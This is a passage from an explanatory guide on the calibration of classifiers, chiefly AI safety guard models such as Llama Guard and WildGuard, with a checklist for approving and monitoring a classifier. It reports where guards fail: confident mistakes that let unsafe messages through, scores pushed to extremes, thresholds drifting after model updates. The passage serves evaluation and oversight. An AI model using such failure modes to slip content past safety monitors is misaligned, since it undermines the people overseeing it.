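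The error also depended on which chatbot had written the answers. For Llama Guard 2, it ranged from 5.8 percent on answers from Qwen to 39.4 percent on answers from Zephyr, though part of this spread may be chance, since each chatbot wrote only a share of the answers. Temperature scaling, fitted on one dataset and applied to the rest, lowered WildGuard's average error on requests only slightly, from 14.4 to 14.0 percent. For the guard that did best on answers, it raised the average error from 11.4 to 14.5 percent.

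More recent guards have similar problems. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven test sets. The table shows six of the guards.

| Guard | Average calibration error | Lowest and highest on a test set | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | 0.088 | 0.019, 0.160 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.095 | 0.025, 0.266 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
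| WildGuard (7B) | 0.109 | 0.021, 0.238 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 0.118 | 0.025, 0.295 | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.127 | 0.034, 0.271 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.138 | 0.032, 0.269 | 0.113 | 0.48 |

Llama Guard 4 ranks in the middle of the 13 guards by calibration error, but its cross-entropy is by far the highest. It is the only one that does worse than the 0.69 a guard would score by always outputting 0.5. Since it classifies far better than chance, the likely cause is a limited number of near-certain mistakes. One unsafe message with an output of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the cross-entropy sum, as much as 13 outputs of 0.5. Even a blocking threshold of 0.01 would let that message through. Lek and colleagues therefore also count how often a guard is wrong with more than 90 percent confidence, which is a useful number to ask any supplier for.

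Calibration error varied widely between the test sets behind these averages. WildGuard's was 0.021 on one set of answers but 0.238 on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. In a comparison run by its developers, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average on all three measures. LLaDA-Guard compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain the text, then converts the result to a probability by assuming that both labels are equally common. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, correcting for that base rate lowers an output of 0.9 to about 0.009.

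A threshold can fail in new conditions even if nobody interprets the outputs as probabilities. *UniGuard* (2026) reports a test in which a guard without calibration training was meant to decide 80 percent of cases and refer the rest. On three new test sets, it decided only 34 to 42 percent. A team that had planned to review 20 percent of the cases would have had to review 58 to 66 percent.

Guards that write out their reasoning before a verdict can also give scores that are nearly all 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8 percent of one such guard's scores were at these extremes. When it was allowed to block only 1 percent of harmless content, the guard kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. A likely reason for the extreme scores is that the verdict follows from the written reasoning, so the softmax output is conditional on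 that text as well as the input. A guard that gave only the label had a calibration error of 4.3 percent, which temperature scaling lowered to 1.5 percent.

Softmax outputs can be well calibrated, at least on familiar data. *SafeLens* (2026) describes a video-screening system in which a fast first stage decides high-confidence cases and passes the rest to a slower stage. The first stage had a calibration error of 0.054, and its outputs above 0.9 were off by 0.031. Both errors were measured on the same validation data used to choose the cut-off, so they could be larger on new videos.

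Another approach is to train a second model to predict when the first is wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) used token probabilities and other signs of uncertainty to decide which content moderation cases to send to human reviewers. They report a better balance of accuracy and cost than existing uncertainty measures gave. But the second model's outputs need checking too. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guard's decision is right, and the best of them had a calibration error of 0.206 on datasets left out of training.

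### What measurement institutes ask of a stated uncertainty

The guide by Harris and colleagues advises device makers and clinicians but has no legal force. It covers pulse signals from optical sensors, such as those in smartwatches. Models use these signals to estimate blood pressure or detect an irregular heartbeat. The guide's main recommendation is that every prediction come with a numerical estimate of its uncertainty, and that someone check whether this estimate is reliable in actual use, including when a diagnosis will rest on a single measurement.

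One of its examples is a doctor who starts treatment if a measured quantity is above a limit. A prediction above the limit alone means at most that the quantity is more likely than not to be above it. If the prediction comes with an interval that contains the true value with 95 percent probability, and the whole interval is above the limit, the doctor can treat with confidence. If the interval includes the limit, a second or more accurate measurement may be better. But if intervals labelled 95 percent contain the true value only 80 percent of the time, the doctor will be too confident.

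For classifiers, the guide describes both the expected calibration error, which is the average gap across bins, and the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. The maximum can expose an error in the range where a decision falls, but it is more sensitive to chance because a single bin with few cases can determine it. For the 1,000 patients in the earlier reliability table, the maximum is 0.14 and the average is 0.057.

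### Approving a classifier

Someone who must decide whether a classifier is fit for use can take these steps in order.

1. Fix the decision and the range of probabilities that matters. Write down what people will do on each side of the threshold and what each error costs. With a threshold of 0.01, the outputs need to be accurate from perhaps 0.003 to 0.03, and confusing 0.6 with 0.8 hardly matters. The step has failed if nobody can put even a rough figure on the costs. If reasonable people propose costs that lead to thresholds of 0.01 and 0.2, the outputs must be accurate over that whole range.

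2. Find out how the labels and base rates arose. Ask whether the labels are single judgments, majority votes or confirmed outcomes, whether anyone removed disputed cases, and whether anyone balanced the classes. An average output far from the known share of ill patients is a sign of a wrong base rate. Labels from majority votes may produce no visible sign if the test labels are majority votes too.

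3. Test on fresh data, separately for each class and for common and isolated inputs. Look first at cases just below the threshold. If 1,000 isolated patients have outputs just under 0.01, about 10 should be ill, and 30 would mean that the doctor should have tested them all. With only 100 such patients and a true risk of 3 percent, there is a 5 percent chance that none is ill, so a clean result proves little. Treat a group that is too small to judge as a failure. For text, compare different wordings of the same message as well. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guards' scores varied between paraphrases, and more so in smaller models.

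4. Run the whole pipeline on generated data with known probabilities. Use the same network, training and recalibration, with a similar number of examples and similar class shares, and include a low-density region where the log-odds change direction. Failure here means outputs on the wrong side of the threshold in that region, even if the overall reliability diagram looks good. A pass is weaker evidence, since real data are usually more complicated than the generator.

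5. Set the rule for abstaining. Combine a cut-off on the output with a separate check for isolated inputs, and decide who will take the referred cases and what extra information they will have. The rule is inadequate if accepted isolated cases contain many more errors than accepted common ones, or if new data produce more referrals than the reviewers can handle.

6. Monitor the classifier after release, and repeat the tests after every update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) offers a simple alarm for guards that keep a fixed threshold while the language model beneath them changes. It counts the guard as damaged if its rate of false alarms at least doubles or falls to half or less. A fall may look like an improvement, but the guard may also be letting more harmful content through. Missed cases are harder to detect, because a patient whose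 output is below the threshold usually gets no further test. Testing a random sample of these patients is the most direct way to find out how many of them are ill.
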